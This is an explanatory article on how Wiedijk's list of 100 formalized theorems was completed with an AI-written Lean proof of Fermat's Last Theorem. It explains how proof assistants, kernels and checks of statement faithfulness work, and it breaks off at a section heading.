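# The completion of the "Formalizing 100 Theorems" list

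## What the list is and what 100% means

*Formalizing 100 Theorems* is a web page on which Freek Wiedijk, a computer scientist at Radboud University in Nijmegen, tracks how many theorems on a list of 100 have a computer-checked proof. The fraction is 100% on the latest version of the page, which Wiedijk revised on 1 November 2026. It had been 99% for more than three years. Kingdon (2023), in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a post to a mailing list for users of the Metamath system, gave the count as 99 in February 2023. The missing theorem was Fermat's Last Theorem (FLT), which says that no positive whole numbers a, b, c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, but the list still lacked a version that a program could check from beginning to end.

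A team of AI agents, copies of Anthropic's model Claude, wrote that version in August 2026. They worked in parallel on Prove2Me, a platform that divides a large proof into small pieces. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the platform marked FLT proved at 10:00:57 pm US Eastern time on 17 August (18 August in UTC), the eleventh day of the run. The mark was provisional because Prove2Me checks each piece separately. That evening, one of the agents told the team that the honest wording was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team recompiled all the pieces outside the platform the next morning and built them as a single project a day later.

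Anthropic announced the result on 4 September in *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who leads a separate, human-written formalization of FLT, confirmed the same day in *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, that this was the last theorem on Wiedijk's list to be formalized.

It is harder to say when the page itself went from 99% to 100%, because it shows only the date of its latest revision. The change most likely came between the announcement and 1 November. About two weeks after the run, Claude was still describing FLT as the one item on the list without a formal proof. Wiedijk also relies on people writing to him with news, so the page can be out of date. *Remaining 100 theorems* (Commelin, 2024) opened a discussion in November 2024 among users of the Lean system about what they still had to prove. One of them pointed out that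 they had reached 80 theorems while Wiedijk's page still credited them with 76.

### What a proof assistant checks

Mathematicians usually check a proof by reading it, which is slow and fallible when the proof is long. Wiles first presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles needed a year and the help of his former student Richard Taylor to close it. According to *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026), the published proof was 129 pages long, relied on many earlier results and took months to verify.

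To formalize a theorem, someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, which Harrison (2008) describes as allowing "only a fixed repertoire of stylized steps", and a program checks whether each step is legal. People write and check these proofs in programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq), Metamath and Mizar.

The work in formalizing a proof lies in the steps that a human author leaves out. The first theorem on the list, the irrationality of the square root of 2, has a proof of a few lines. *Ten Formal Proof Sketches*, by Wiedijk, puts Hardy and Wright's textbook version beside a formal outline. Suppose √2 = a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a² is even, and therefore a is even and equals 2c for some integer c. Substituting gives 4c² = 2b², or b² = 2c², so b is also even, which contradicts the assumption that a/b is in lowest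 terms.

Few readers stop at "a² is even, and therefore a is even". A proof assistant needs a reason for it. The reason is that every whole number is even or odd, and that the square of an odd number is odd: if a = 2k + 1, then a² = 4k² + 4k + 1, which is twice 2k² + 2k, plus 1. In Lean, that small theorem about odd squares can look like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem odd_square (a : ℕ) (h : ∃ k : ℕ, a = 2 * k + 1) :
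    ∃ m : ℕ, a * a = 2 * m + 1 := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  exact ⟨2 * k * k + 2 * k, by rw [hk]; ring⟩
```

The statement runs from the name `odd_square` to the sign `:=`. It takes a natural number a and a hypothesis h that there exists (∃) a k with a = 2k + 1, and it concludes that there exists an m with a·a = 2m + 1. The last two lines are the proof. The first takes k from the hypothesis. The second uses 2k² + 2k as m and proves the equation in two steps, where `rw [hk]` replaces a with 2k + 1 and `ring` does the elementary algebra.

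The first line of the example loads Mathlib, the main community library of formalized mathematics for Lean. Mathlib provides the `ring` command, along with definitions and theorems that a formal proof can build on. An author writing in Lean can cite only what somebody has already formalized, unlike an author writing for people, who can cite anything in the literature. This restriction is no obstacle for the square root of 2, but it caused most of the work for FLT, since much of the number theory in Wiles's argument was not in Mathlib.

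`ring` is a fairly elaborate program and might contain mistakes, but it outputs an explicit chain of elementary steps, which a second, much smaller program called the kernel checks. If `ring` produces a bad step, the kernel rejects the proof, so trust in the result rests on the kernel, not on the many tools that help people write proofs. Metamath takes this idea furthest. Its rules are so few that, according to its contributor David A. Wheeler, people have independently written more than a dozen checkers for them, and five of these, each in a different programming language, routinely check the whole library.

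The kernel starts from axioms, which are statements that the system accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. `propext` treats two propositions as equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets an author treat equivalent objects as a single object, the way 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that is not empty. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem rests on, and it is well worth running for a surprising theorem.

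The security company Trail of Bits gave a good demonstration in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a few days after Anthropic's announcement. Its researchers had found a fault in how Lean extracts part of a text. For a position extremely far beyond the end of the text, Lean's logical definition gives an empty piece, but the compiled code returned the whole text. From these two results they proved that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so they could then "prove" FLT in a few lines, and the editor showed its usual check marks. `#print axioms` exposed the trick by listing, besides the three standard axioms, a fourth that Lean adds whenever a proof relies on the result of compiled code. The fault was not in the kernel, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

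An unfinished proof leaves a similar trace. An author who does not yet know how to justify a step can write `sorry` in its place, and Lean accepts the file with a warning. It is normal to write down the main theorem first, break it into smaller claims, and replace each `sorry` with a proof later. The theorem is not fully proved until every `sorry` is gone. Anthropic's proof of FLT contains none, and it uses only the three standard axioms.

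### Where the list came from

Paul and Jack Abad compiled the 100 theorems in 1999 as "The Hundred Greatest Theorems", before Wiedijk's page existed. A set of slides by users of the proof assistant ACL2, also titled *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, quotes the Abads' three criteria: a theorem's place in the literature, the quality of its proof, and "the unexpectedness of the result". The Abads did not consider how hard a theorem would be to formalize.

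The connection came in November 2002, when Wiedijk sent a short message headed *List* to the forum of Mizar users. He offered a link to the Abads' theorems to anyone looking for a subject for another Mizar article, and asked which of the 100 were already in Mizar's library. The page that followed extended the question to other systems, and people soon used it to compare them. In *The QED manifesto revisited* (2007), Wiedijk wanted to survey the systems closest to the old goal of a single computer-checked library of all mathematics, so he chose the five in which the most theorems from the list had been formalized. Wheeler says that others also judge proof assistants by the list, "rightly or wrongly".

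On the page, Wiedijk calls the selection "rather arbitrary" and most of the theorems "rather elementary", though nice to look at. He also keeps a second list of theorems whose absence people have complained about. The elementary entries include the rule that a number is divisible by 3 when the sum of its digits is, and the theorem that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles. Each counts as much as Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the undecidability of the continuum hypothesis or Fermat's Last Theorem.

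In *Formalising Fermat*, a talk given when the count stood at 98, Buzzard (2022) called some of the entries completely trivial as mathematics and put most of the others at undergraduate or master's level. He added that five years of work with proof assistants had taught him that this does not make them trivial to formalize. Even so, the last theorem on the list was far harder to formalize than the ones before it, so a count of 99% in 2023 did not mean that the task was nearly done.

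### How the page counts

A theorem counts once it has been proved in any one proof assistant, so the 100% is a combined figure for all systems. A single system may have fewer than 100. The Metamath community's own tally, for instance, lists 74 theorems proved and 26 still to do.

The four color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any map in the plane so that neighbouring regions differ, shows how the rule works. It is one of the 26 theorems on the list that Metamath lacks, and Mizar lacks it too. In November 2025 it was also one of 18 on the Lean community's page *Missing theorems from Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 theorems*. By then it had still counted towards the total for many years, because Georges Gonthier had proved it in Coq. His proof gives users of other systems little direct help, because each proof assistant has its own language and library, and moving a large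 proof between them usually means redoing much of the work.

The page is also an incomplete record of what people have formalized. Wiedijk includes a system if it has a significant number of the theorems, or if it has one that no other system has. He ranks the systems by how many of the theorems each has, with Lean now first, and lists the formalizations under each theorem by that ranking, not by date. Under the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out among large numbers, Lean's entry comes first and Metamath's comes fourth, although Mario Carneiro's Metamath proof dates from June 2016 and the Lean project finished its own in April 2024.

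The list underlines the difficult proofs. All the others are no serious challenge "given a week or two", in the opinion of a "John" who is presumably John Harrison, who created HOL Light. A theorem's name is in italics if nobody has formalized it yet, so at 100% no name should be italicized. A formalization is in italics if its proof is constructive, which means that it shows how to build whatever it claims to exist and doesn't use the law of excluded middle, the rule that either a statement or its negation must hold. A constructive proof assumes less than an ordinary one, and some theorems cannot have one. For example, Metamath's contributors have shown that the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem, which is also on the list, is equivalent to excluded middle.

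Credit goes to whoever did the work, and by now that includes AI systems. The HOL Light proof of Green's theorem stands under the names of "Claude Code with John Harrison", and the one for the continuum hypothesis under Claude Code alone. (Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool.)

A proof counts even if it is outside a system's main library. In a 2024 discussion among Lean users, Commelin said that their measure was "formalized in Lean" and not "formalized in Mathlib", since otherwise they could not have counted the continuum hypothesis. An entry also does not guarantee that the proof still runs. Wheeler notes that users of some systems have not updated older proofs for newer versions of the software, and that those proofs are in effect lost. The number on the page is best read as a count of theorems that people have formalized at some time.

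It is also not always clear what counts as the theorem, because many entries are names, and a name can cover several results of different strength. In the same discussion, a Lean user asked whether proving any one of the many versions of the isoperimetric inequality, which says that a circle encloses the largest area for a given perimeter, would be enough to cross that theorem off. Buzzard replied that Wiedijk has "a very liberal interpretation of what counts". The kernel only checks a proof against the statement that somebody typed, so people have to judge whether that statement deserves the theorem's name.

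## Stating a listed theorem in formal language

The entries on Wiedijk's page are only names, so anyone formalizing one must first decide exactly what to prove. The result has value only if the formal statement is faithful, meaning it has the same content as the theorem in the mathematical literature.

### From names to statements

For the fundamental theorem of algebra, the choice of formal statement hardly matters. The theorem is that every non-constant polynomial with complex coefficients has a complex root. *The Top 100 Theorems in Isabelle* gives the hypothesis as `¬ constant (poly p)` and the conclusion as `∃z::complex. poly p z = 0`. The Lean version, on the Lean community's *100 theorems* page, has the hypothesis `0 < f.degree` instead, which is equivalent because a complex polynomial has degree above 0 exactly when it is not constant. Many textbooks give a version that sounds stronger,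 in which a polynomial of degree n has n roots, counted with multiplicity. It follows from the one-root version, because dividing by x − z, where z is a root, lowers the degree by one, and one can repeat this until only a constant is left.

Read literally, the Isabelle statement of the denumerability of the rational numbers is weaker than the theorem's name. A set is denumerable if its members pair off one to one with the natural numbers. The Isabelle statement is `∃f :: nat ⇒ rat. surj f`, which means that some function from the natural numbers to the rationals takes every rational as a value. It may take the same value many times, like a list of all fractions that contains both 1/2 and 2/4. Since a function from the natural numbers can also cover a set with three members, the statement doesn't say that there are infinitely many rationals. That is obvious, so few people would object to leaving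 it out. For the non-denumerability of the real numbers, Isabelle has the same formula with `real` in place of `rat` and a "not" in front. This version is as strong as the name, because if no list covers the reals even with repetitions, no one-to-one pairing exists either.

"Bezout's Theorem" is the name of two different results, so a reader who sees only the name could mistake which one is on the list. One says that the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers a and b equals xa + yb for some integers x and y. For 12 and 42, for example, it is 6 = 4·12 − 1·42. The other, from geometry, says that two curves of degrees m and n in the complex projective plane with no common component meet in exactly mn points, counted with multiplicity. The twelve systems that *Formalizing 100 Theorems* credits with this entry proved the result on common divisors, which belongs in a first course on number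 theory. The geometric theorem appears in lean-eval's *Problems*, a catalogue of theorems chosen because they are hard for current AI models to prove.

Some theorems on the list have names that are false if taken literally. A right angle can be trisected with ruler and compass, so "the impossibility of trisecting the angle" must mean that no method works for every angle. Isabelle's statement is about the 60-degree angle, which is enough to rule out a general method. Other formal statements are narrower than the theorem's name. Wheeler notes that Metamath's theorem on the sum of an arithmetic series is "not fully general", though it would be easy to extend, and it still counts towards Metamath's total.

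The undecidability of the continuum hypothesis takes the most preparation to state. The hypothesis is that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The theorem is that ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, can neither prove nor refute it. Because the theorem is about what axioms can prove, a formalizer has to define the axioms and the hypothesis as mathematical objects, in effect strings of symbols, in order to reason about the structures in which they hold, called models.

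The Isabelle entry, by Emmanuel Gunther and three colleagues, consists of two such statements. Both start from a model M of ZFC that is countable and transitive (every member of a set in M is also in M). The first is that M has an extension, also a model of ZFC, in which the continuum hypothesis holds, and the second is that M has one in which the hypothesis fails. Anything that ZFC proves holds in every model of ZFC, so ZFC proves neither the hypothesis nor its negation. The two formal statements don't include that last step. They also assume that a countable transitive model exists, which is stronger than the usual assumption that ZFC is consistent. Logicians know how to close both gaps, but a reader has to know some logic to see why these statements count as the listed theorem, which isn't necessary for the irrationality of the square root of 2.

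### The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is very hard to prove but easy to state. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, quotes the statement at the top of Anthropic's proof. It is as follows, with comments after the double dashes, which Lean ignores:

```lean
theorem fermat_last_theorem
    (n : ℕ) (hn : 3 ≤ n)      -- an exponent, at least 3
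    (a b c : ℕ)               -- three natural numbers
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) -- a and b are positive
    (hc : 0 < c) :            -- and so is c
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n     -- the equation fails
```

The symbol `ℕ` stands for Lean's natural numbers, which start at 0, and `(n : ℕ)` introduces n as one of them. `(hn : 3 ≤ n)` is the hypothesis that n is at least 3, which for whole numbers is the same as "greater than 2". The label `hn` lets a proof refer to this hypothesis. The next lines introduce a, b and c and require each to be positive. The last colon separates what is given from the conclusion that follows. The statement covers all n, a, b and c that satisfy the hypotheses. The signs `+` and `^` are ordinary addition and powers, and `≠` means that the two sides are not equal.

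Mathlib's *Statement of Fermat's Last Theorem* builds the same claim in three layers:

```lean
def FermatLastTheoremWith (R : Type*) [Semiring R] (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c : R, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n

def FermatLastTheoremFor (n : ℕ) : Prop := FermatLastTheoremWith ℕ n

def FermatLastTheorem : Prop := ∀ n ≥ 3, FermatLastTheoremFor n
```

The first layer covers one exponent and any semiring R, which is a number system with addition and multiplication. The second fixes R as the natural numbers, and the third covers every exponent from 3 up. The keyword `def` marks these as definitions, which name the claim without asserting that it is true, so Mathlib could include the statement before anyone had a formal proof. The only real difference from the other version is that it has `a ≠ 0` instead of `0 < a`, which are equivalent for natural numbers. As Asher notes, Anthropic's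 repository also proves Mathlib's version, and according to Anthropic a comparison tool confirmed the match.

Mathlib also has some small theorems that test the definition. The *Documentation Verification Report* for this part of the library lists theorems that the claim fails for exponents 1 and 2, that it holds for exponent 0, and that the versions for integers and rational numbers are equivalent to the one for natural numbers. These results are as expected, since 1 + 1 = 2 is a solution for exponent 1, and the equation would be 1 + 1 = 1 for exponent 0. A mistyped definition would probably have made at least one of these theorems impossible to prove. The choice of number system also matters. According to the documentation, in a copy hosted by HepLean, the claim is false for real numbers with exponent 3, because 1³ + 1³ is the cube of the cube root of 2.

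Every part of the statement serves a purpose. Without `ha`, a could be 0, and 0ⁿ + bⁿ = bⁿ would be a counterexample for every n. With `2 ≤ n` in place of `3 ≤ n`, the statement would be false because 3² + 4² = 5².

### How statements go wrong

Errors like these two are the less dangerous kind, because they make the statement false. Nobody can prove it, and whoever tries may find the counterexample. On Prove2Me, the platform on which Claude proved FLT, an agent can show that a statement is false by proving its negation. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from another project, in which one agent proposed a lemma that lacked a condition for a boundary case. A second agent disproved the lemma, and the first then posted a corrected version. Anthropic reports a similar case from the FLT run, in which a Claude agent approved a lemma as a reviewer and another agent then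 found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had "argued instead of computed".

It is worse if the statement is true but is not the intended theorem, because then a proof may well exist and everything looks fine. The extreme case is a theorem whose hypotheses contradict each other:

```lean
theorem empty_fermat (n : ℕ) (h₁ : 3 ≤ n) (h₂ : n < 3) (a b c : ℕ) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by omega
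```

The theorem has the same conclusion as Fermat's Last Theorem, but its proof is one word, a command for simple arithmetic. The proof works because the hypotheses require n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, which is impossible, and anything follows from a contradiction. The contradiction is easy to see here, but in practice it is more likely to be inside a definition that requires properties no object can have together.

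Lean cannot forbid theorems whose hypotheses can never all be true, because mathematicians need them. Every proof by contradiction contains some. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem supposes that a counterexample exists and derives properties of it until they contradict each other, so all the theorems about that counterexample describe something that does not exist.

An extra hypothesis can also weaken a theorem without making it vacuous. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026), a paper on a method for auditing Lean proofs, gives an example based on another entry on the list, the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means. For two numbers, the inequality is √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 for all nonnegative a and b. If an AI agent writes `1 ≤ a` and `1 ≤ b` instead of `0 ≤ a` and `0 ≤ b`, Lean accepts the statement and its proof, but the result no longer covers numbers below 1.

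*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) shows two other failures with the extreme value theorem, which states that a continuous function f on a compact set K reaches its maximum. The faithful conclusion is `∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x`, meaning that a single point x in K satisfies the inequality for every y in K. The first failure is to omit the hypothesis that K is not empty. A person would hardly think to mention it, but the statement is false without it, since an empty set contains no such x. The second failure is to swap the quantifiers and write `∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x`. This statement is trivial because x may depend on y, so one can choose x = y, and a program that looks for proofs will succeed at once.

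Boundary cases like this occur throughout the list. One entry gives the number of derangements, the ways of rearranging n objects so that none stays in its place, as n!/e rounded to the nearest whole number. For n = 0 the formula gives 1/e ≈ 0.37, which rounds to 0, but there is one way to rearrange no objects, which is to do nothing. *The Top 100 Theorems in Isabelle* therefore includes the hypothesis `n ≠ 0`, which a textbook might well leave out.

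The last common source of trouble is notation that means something slightly different in Lean. A Lean function must return a value for every input of the right type, so the library assigns values where mathematicians would leave the function undefined. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) lists the main conventions in its instructions to an AI judge. Division by 0 gives 0, subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, and division of whole numbers rounds down. These conventions don't make Lean inconsistent, but they do lead to odd theorems. *Some Junk Theorems in Lean* collects these, including one that gives a value for the Riemann zeta function at 1, where it is undefined in ordinary mathematics.

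Rewriting Fermat's Last Theorem as aⁿ + bⁿ − cⁿ ≠ 0 changes nothing on paper but makes it false for Lean's natural numbers. With a = b = 1, c = 2 and n = 3, the left side is 2 − 8, which Lean evaluates to 0 because natural numbers can't be negative. Mickus and Petkevičius saw a similar slip while watching an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, work on a research problem. The model wrote the seventh root of 12 as `12 ^ (1 / 7)`. Lean took 1 and 7 to be natural numbers and rounded 1/7 down to 0, so the result was 12⁰ = 1.

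A convention may also be harmless, but somebody has to check. Isabelle's theorem on Pythagorean triples gives one side of the triangle as a = p² − q², with natural numbers throughout. If q were larger than p, the difference would be 0. The theorem also assumes that a is odd, which rules out 0.

The kernel cannot catch any of these errors, because all the bad statements above are legal Lean and the kernel is not given the textbook theorem to compare them with. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a proof by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that no algorithm can always decide whether a formalization has kept the meaning of the original. The three had found an AI-written formalization of a result on the Navier–Stokes equations whose hypotheses about derivatives differed from those in the paper.

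### How people check that a statement is faithful

The basic way to check a formal statement is to have someone who knows both the mathematics and the proof assistant read it, along with every definition it depends on. This is quick for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement uses only natural numbers, addition, powers and comparison. It takes longer for the continuum hypothesis, where the reader must also read the definitions of a formula, a model and the axioms of ZFC. If the library already has a statement that experts trust, the reader can compare the new statement with that one instead. People checked the statement of the Riemann hypothesis this way in November 2026, when a Lean proof of about 17.4 million lines appeared. According to Mickus and Petkevičius, they confirmed that the final statement and its definitions matched Mathlib's, without reading every lemma by hand.

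Reading only the final statement and the definitions it uses is enough because the kernel checks the proof. If the statement is faithful and the kernel accepts a complete proof of it, a strange intermediate lemma cannot make the result wrong. The lemma may be useless or misnamed, but it is still true as written. Anthropic reports that in the FLT run, humans wrote only the one-line goal, while Claude agents wrote all the other statements and reviewed many of them. A human therefore has to check only that line and Mathlib's definitions. People who want to use a lemma labelled "Mazur's theorem" elsewhere would still need to check that it matches what Mazur proved.

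Chen and colleagues built Prove2Me around this idea. Before a project opens, humans check a short core, which consists of the goal, the definitions behind it and the main intermediate results. The project's proposer must confirm each statement individually, and a moderator also reviews them. Nobody can edit these statements after publication. Agents can then add any number of lemmas without a human check.

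The person who confirms the core may not be able to read Lean, so the platform has a step that Chen and colleagues call read-back. A second AI agent translates the Lean statement and its definitions into ordinary mathematical language without seeing the paper or textbook they came from. If it had the source, it might report what the statement was supposed to mean rather than what it actually means. The person then compares the translation with the source.

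Their example comes from a project on a problem of Paul Erdős. The Lean statement is a one-line equivalence between two properties of n and M, which are defined separately. In the read-back, the agent explains that, given n < M, the first property is that some set of numbers from n + 1 to M has product n!, and the second is that some set from the same range has product M!/(n!)². It adds that the statement does not require the two sets to be complements of each other, that either may be empty, with product 1, and that n = 0 is allowed. A mathematician can judge these remarks without knowing Lean. Omitting the complement requirement is harmless, though it might look like an error because the source is about complements. The product of all the numbers from n + 1 to M is M!/n!, so whenever a set has one of the two products, the remaining numbers have the other. Read-back still depends on the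 agent translating correctly and the human noticing any discrepancy, but it makes explicit details that are easy to miss in the code.

People would also like a program to do the whole check, particularly when AI systems produce statements by the thousand, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how well various AI systems translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. The paper's own agent produced Lean code that compiled for 87.2% of them, but only 57.7% passed the test for faithfulness. Part of the gap arose because the judge wrongly rejected some translations and 18 of the original statements were defective.

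Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) report a lower figure in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, where only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful. Chen and colleagues cite this number as a reason for keeping humans in the loop. However, the experiment tested whether Lean could help to pick the right answer to a mathematics problem, not whether models could formalize theorems. Bourigault and colleagues took 378 short-answer problems from MATH-500, a standard test set, and had a small language model write 32 solutions to each. A second small model, with about 7 billion parameters, translated the most common answers into Lean statements, and a program then searched for proofs. The program proved at least one answer for 28% of the problems, and 314 statements in all.

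An automatic check classified 73.6% of these 314 statements as true and not trivial. One person then examined a sample of 45 statements of different kinds. All six plain arithmetic identities were faithful, but none of the six statements with more structure were, such as claims that a number with certain properties exists. For a problem with the answer 129, for instance, the model had produced the statement that there is a number n with n > 125 and n = 129, which is true but leaves out the conditions that made 129 the answer. Trivial identities, of the form X = X, were not faithful either. The 43% comes from weighting these rates by how common each kind was among the 314.

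The figure rests on a handful of examples per kind and one person's judgment. If only 61% of the arithmetic identities were faithful, six out of six would still come up about one time in twenty. The figure also describes a weak model on school-level problems, so it is very little evidence about the statements on Wiedijk's list or the much stronger agents that formalized FLT. The gap between 73.6% and 43% is more useful. The automatic check could detect that a statement was true and not trivial, but not that it had dropped the problem. Statements that dropped the problem are easier to prove, so they are probably over-represented among the proved ones.

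Newer models are better judges, though they still make mistakes. In *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, Venturim, Estrada and colleagues (2026) built a tool that matches the theorems in a paper with a Lean project. A language model decides only whether the statements agree, and an ordinary program checks whether the proofs are complete, so an error by the model cannot cause an unproved Lean theorem to be marked as proved. In tests of the tool, Mickus and Petkevičius report, 17.9% of the theorems that Gemini 3.8 Flash passed as formalized had weakened statements. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognized only 52.4% of the theorems that had been formalized.

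*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a test of faithfulness that needs no judge, for problems with a single correct answer. The test is to leave the answer blank in the formal statement, fill in two different values, and try to prove both versions. If Lean accepts both proofs, the statement cannot be faithful to the problem. The test flagged 1.8% of the problems when GPT-5.6 Sol had written the statements. Across a larger set of runs, it flagged 225 statements. Two AI judges had at first called 17 of those faithful, and both changed their verdict on all 17 when they learned that two answers had passed. The true share of unfaithful statements must be higher, since the test misses any statement that is wrong in a way that still allows only one answer.

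## The first 99 theorems: choosing a system and writing proofs by hand

For each of the first 99 theorems, once the statement was settled, a person wrote the proof in a proof assistant of their choice, usually the one they already knew. The choice still matters because the systems on Wiedijk's page are based on different logics, automate different amounts of the work and have very different libraries.

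### How proof assistants differ

Most of the systems use one of three logical foundations. Metamath and Mizar are based on set theory, in which every object, including each number, is a set. HOL Light, ProofPower and the main version of Isabelle are based on higher-order logic, in which every object has a type, such as "natural number", and a statement can be about all properties of the natural numbers as well as all natural numbers. Lean and Rocq use dependent type theory, in which a type can also depend on a value, such as the type of vectors of length n.

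The entry for mathematical induction shows the difference. In Lean, the principle is an ordinary theorem:

```lean
theorem induction_principle (P : ℕ → Prop) (h₀ : P 0)
    (h : ∀ k, P k → P (k + 1)) (n : ℕ) : P n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => exact h₀
  | succ k hk => exact h k hk
```

Here `P : ℕ → Prop` is an arbitrary property of natural numbers. Mizar's language cannot state "for every property P", so the entry on the Mizar page is a "scheme", a template that an author fills in with a particular property at each use. In ACL2, a largely automatic prover, induction is a built-in rule of reasoning, which is presumably why the ACL2 users' slides, *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, list it as unproved, although the users rely on it all the time.

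The foundations also differ in strength, but this rarely matters for the list. It matters more clearly for Borel determinacy, a theorem outside the list that Manthe (2025) proved in *A formalization of Borel determinacy in Lean*. The theorem is about infinite games in which two players take turns choosing moves, and a set fixed in advance determines which sequences of moves win for the first player. If the set is not too complicated (a Borel set), one of the players has a winning strategy. The logician Harvey Friedman showed around 1970 that any proof needs the axiom of replacement, a part of ZFC that goes beyond what higher-order logic provides. Lean's type theory is slightly stronger than ZFC, so Manthe could follow a published proof closely, whereas a HOL Light user would first have to add an axiom.

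Metamath's contributors have a second library that uses a deliberately weaker logic, without the law of excluded middle. Many of the list's number-theory theorems can be proved there. According to Wheeler, the contributors have also shown that the full intermediate value theorem cannot be proved in that library, though a version for strictly monotonic functions can. The rule that a set with n members has 2ⁿ subsets cannot be proved in general either, because without excluded middle nobody can show that a one-member set has only two subsets, the empty set and the whole set.

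Automation makes more difference to the daily work. Harrison's *HOL Light* describes a system with an "extremely small logical kernel" that users can extend with their own programs for finding proofs. As with `ring` in Lean, the kernel checks whatever these programs produce. Metamath's checkers have no such programs, and its library contains every step in full. This makes checking very fast, and Wheeler reports that one checker takes less than five seconds for the entire library and another takes 0.7 seconds. It also gives authors a lot to write down. In June 2016, Metamath's proofs of the listed theorems used 12,151 of the 28,366 theorems in its library, and constructing the complex numbers took 3,014 theorems.

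The two approaches can be combined. *Conversion of HOL Light proofs into Metamath* (Carneiro, 2014) gives an algorithm that first rewrites a HOL Light proof in a Metamath version of higher-order logic and then embeds that logic in set theory. Metamath's simple checkers can then confirm a proof found with HOL Light's automation.

For a given theorem, the most important factor is usually whether the library already has the necessary definitions, which depends partly on how general its maintainers want them to be. In the discussion that Commelin opened in November 2024, Lean users went through the 20 theorems they still lacked, many of them from school plane geometry. One was Ceva's theorem, which gives the condition for three lines through the corners of a triangle to meet in a point. Two people had written a proof that was never added to Mathlib. Another contributor, Joseph Myers, objected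 that it covered only triangles in a plane, when most of the argument should work for the corresponding shapes in any dimension. Green's theorem was missing for a similar reason. The mathematician Sébastien Gouëzel regarded it as a special case of Stokes' theorem, which Mathlib did not have because the library lacked differential forms, the objects that theorem is about. Mizar's smaller community had proved Ceva's theorem by then.

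The systems also differ in how a proof reads. A Mizar proof is declarative, meaning that the author writes a chain of claims, each with its reasons, in a language close to English. A mathematician can follow much of it without a computer. Mizar's version of the first theorem on the list is "p is prime implies sqrt p is irrational", which covers the square roots of all primes, including 2. A typical HOL Light proof is procedural, meaning that it is a list of commands that transform the goal until nothing is left to prove. A reader usually has to run it to see the goal at each step. Isabelle and Lean allow both styles.

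### The count for each system

HOL Light had the most theorems for much of the list's history. In December 2008, it and Mizar were ahead of all other systems. According to Wheeler, this is why Wiedijk used them as his main examples in an introduction to formal proof that month. The table gives later counts and Wiedijk's current ranking of the systems.

| System | Spring 2020 | 2023 | 2024–2025 | Rank, 1 November 2026 |
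|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 29 | | 80 (Nov. 2024), 82 (Nov. 2025) | 1 |
| HOL Light | 86 | 87 | | 2 |
| Isabelle | 83 | 89 | | 3 |
| Rocq (Coq) | 70 | | | 4 |
| Metamath | 74 | | 74 (Oct. 2025) | 5 |
| Mizar | 69 | | 71 (June 2025) | 6 |
| ACL2 | 18 | 44 | | 7 |
| ProofPower | 43 | | | 8 |

Wheeler recorded the 2020 figures in April, and Shipman found the same figures for the top five systems in May (*Questions on proof assistants*, 2020). The 2023 figures come from the ACL2 slides, and the later ones come from the communities' own pages.

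Lean's count has grown by far the fastest. In May 2019 Wiedijk's page listed only one Lean theorem, partly because nobody had told him about the others. The Lean community counted 82 in November 2025. Since Lean now ranks above Isabelle, which had 89 in 2023, it must have gained at least seven more within a year. AI systems wrote at least two of Lean's current entries, Fermat's Last Theorem and Green's theorem.

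A low count may only mean that a system's users are busy with something else. ACL2's users mostly verify hardware designs. The slides include the question "Why don't we just prove the theorems?", and the count for ACL2 more than doubled in three years. Likewise, Wheeler notes that nobody working in Metamath made a significant effort on the list until 2014. Metamath's count reached 74 by April 2020 and was still 74 in October 2025, although contributors had meanwhile re-proved many of the theorems in the weaker logic.

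### What takes more than "a week or two"

Harrison's remark that most of the list needs only "a week or two" is an expert's estimate, since he wrote most of HOL Light's entries and much of the library behind them. Beginners need longer. A student of the mathematician Floris van Doorn spent a bachelor's project formalizing the impossibility of trisecting the angle in Lean and had mostly finished when the project ended. Another Lean user considered giving a student Puiseux's theorem, on solving polynomial equations with series that have fractional exponents, but decided the mathematics was too hard.

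The ACL2 slides divide the theorems in a similar way. Of the 56 that ACL2 lacked, they class seven as elementary and only two as hard, the four color theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem. They sort the other 47 by subject, with 24 in analysis and 14 in geometry. For most of these, the difficulty is in building up the subject, after which several theorems follow with fairly little work. Three theorems on the list took much more work than this, each for a different reason.

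### The prime number theorem

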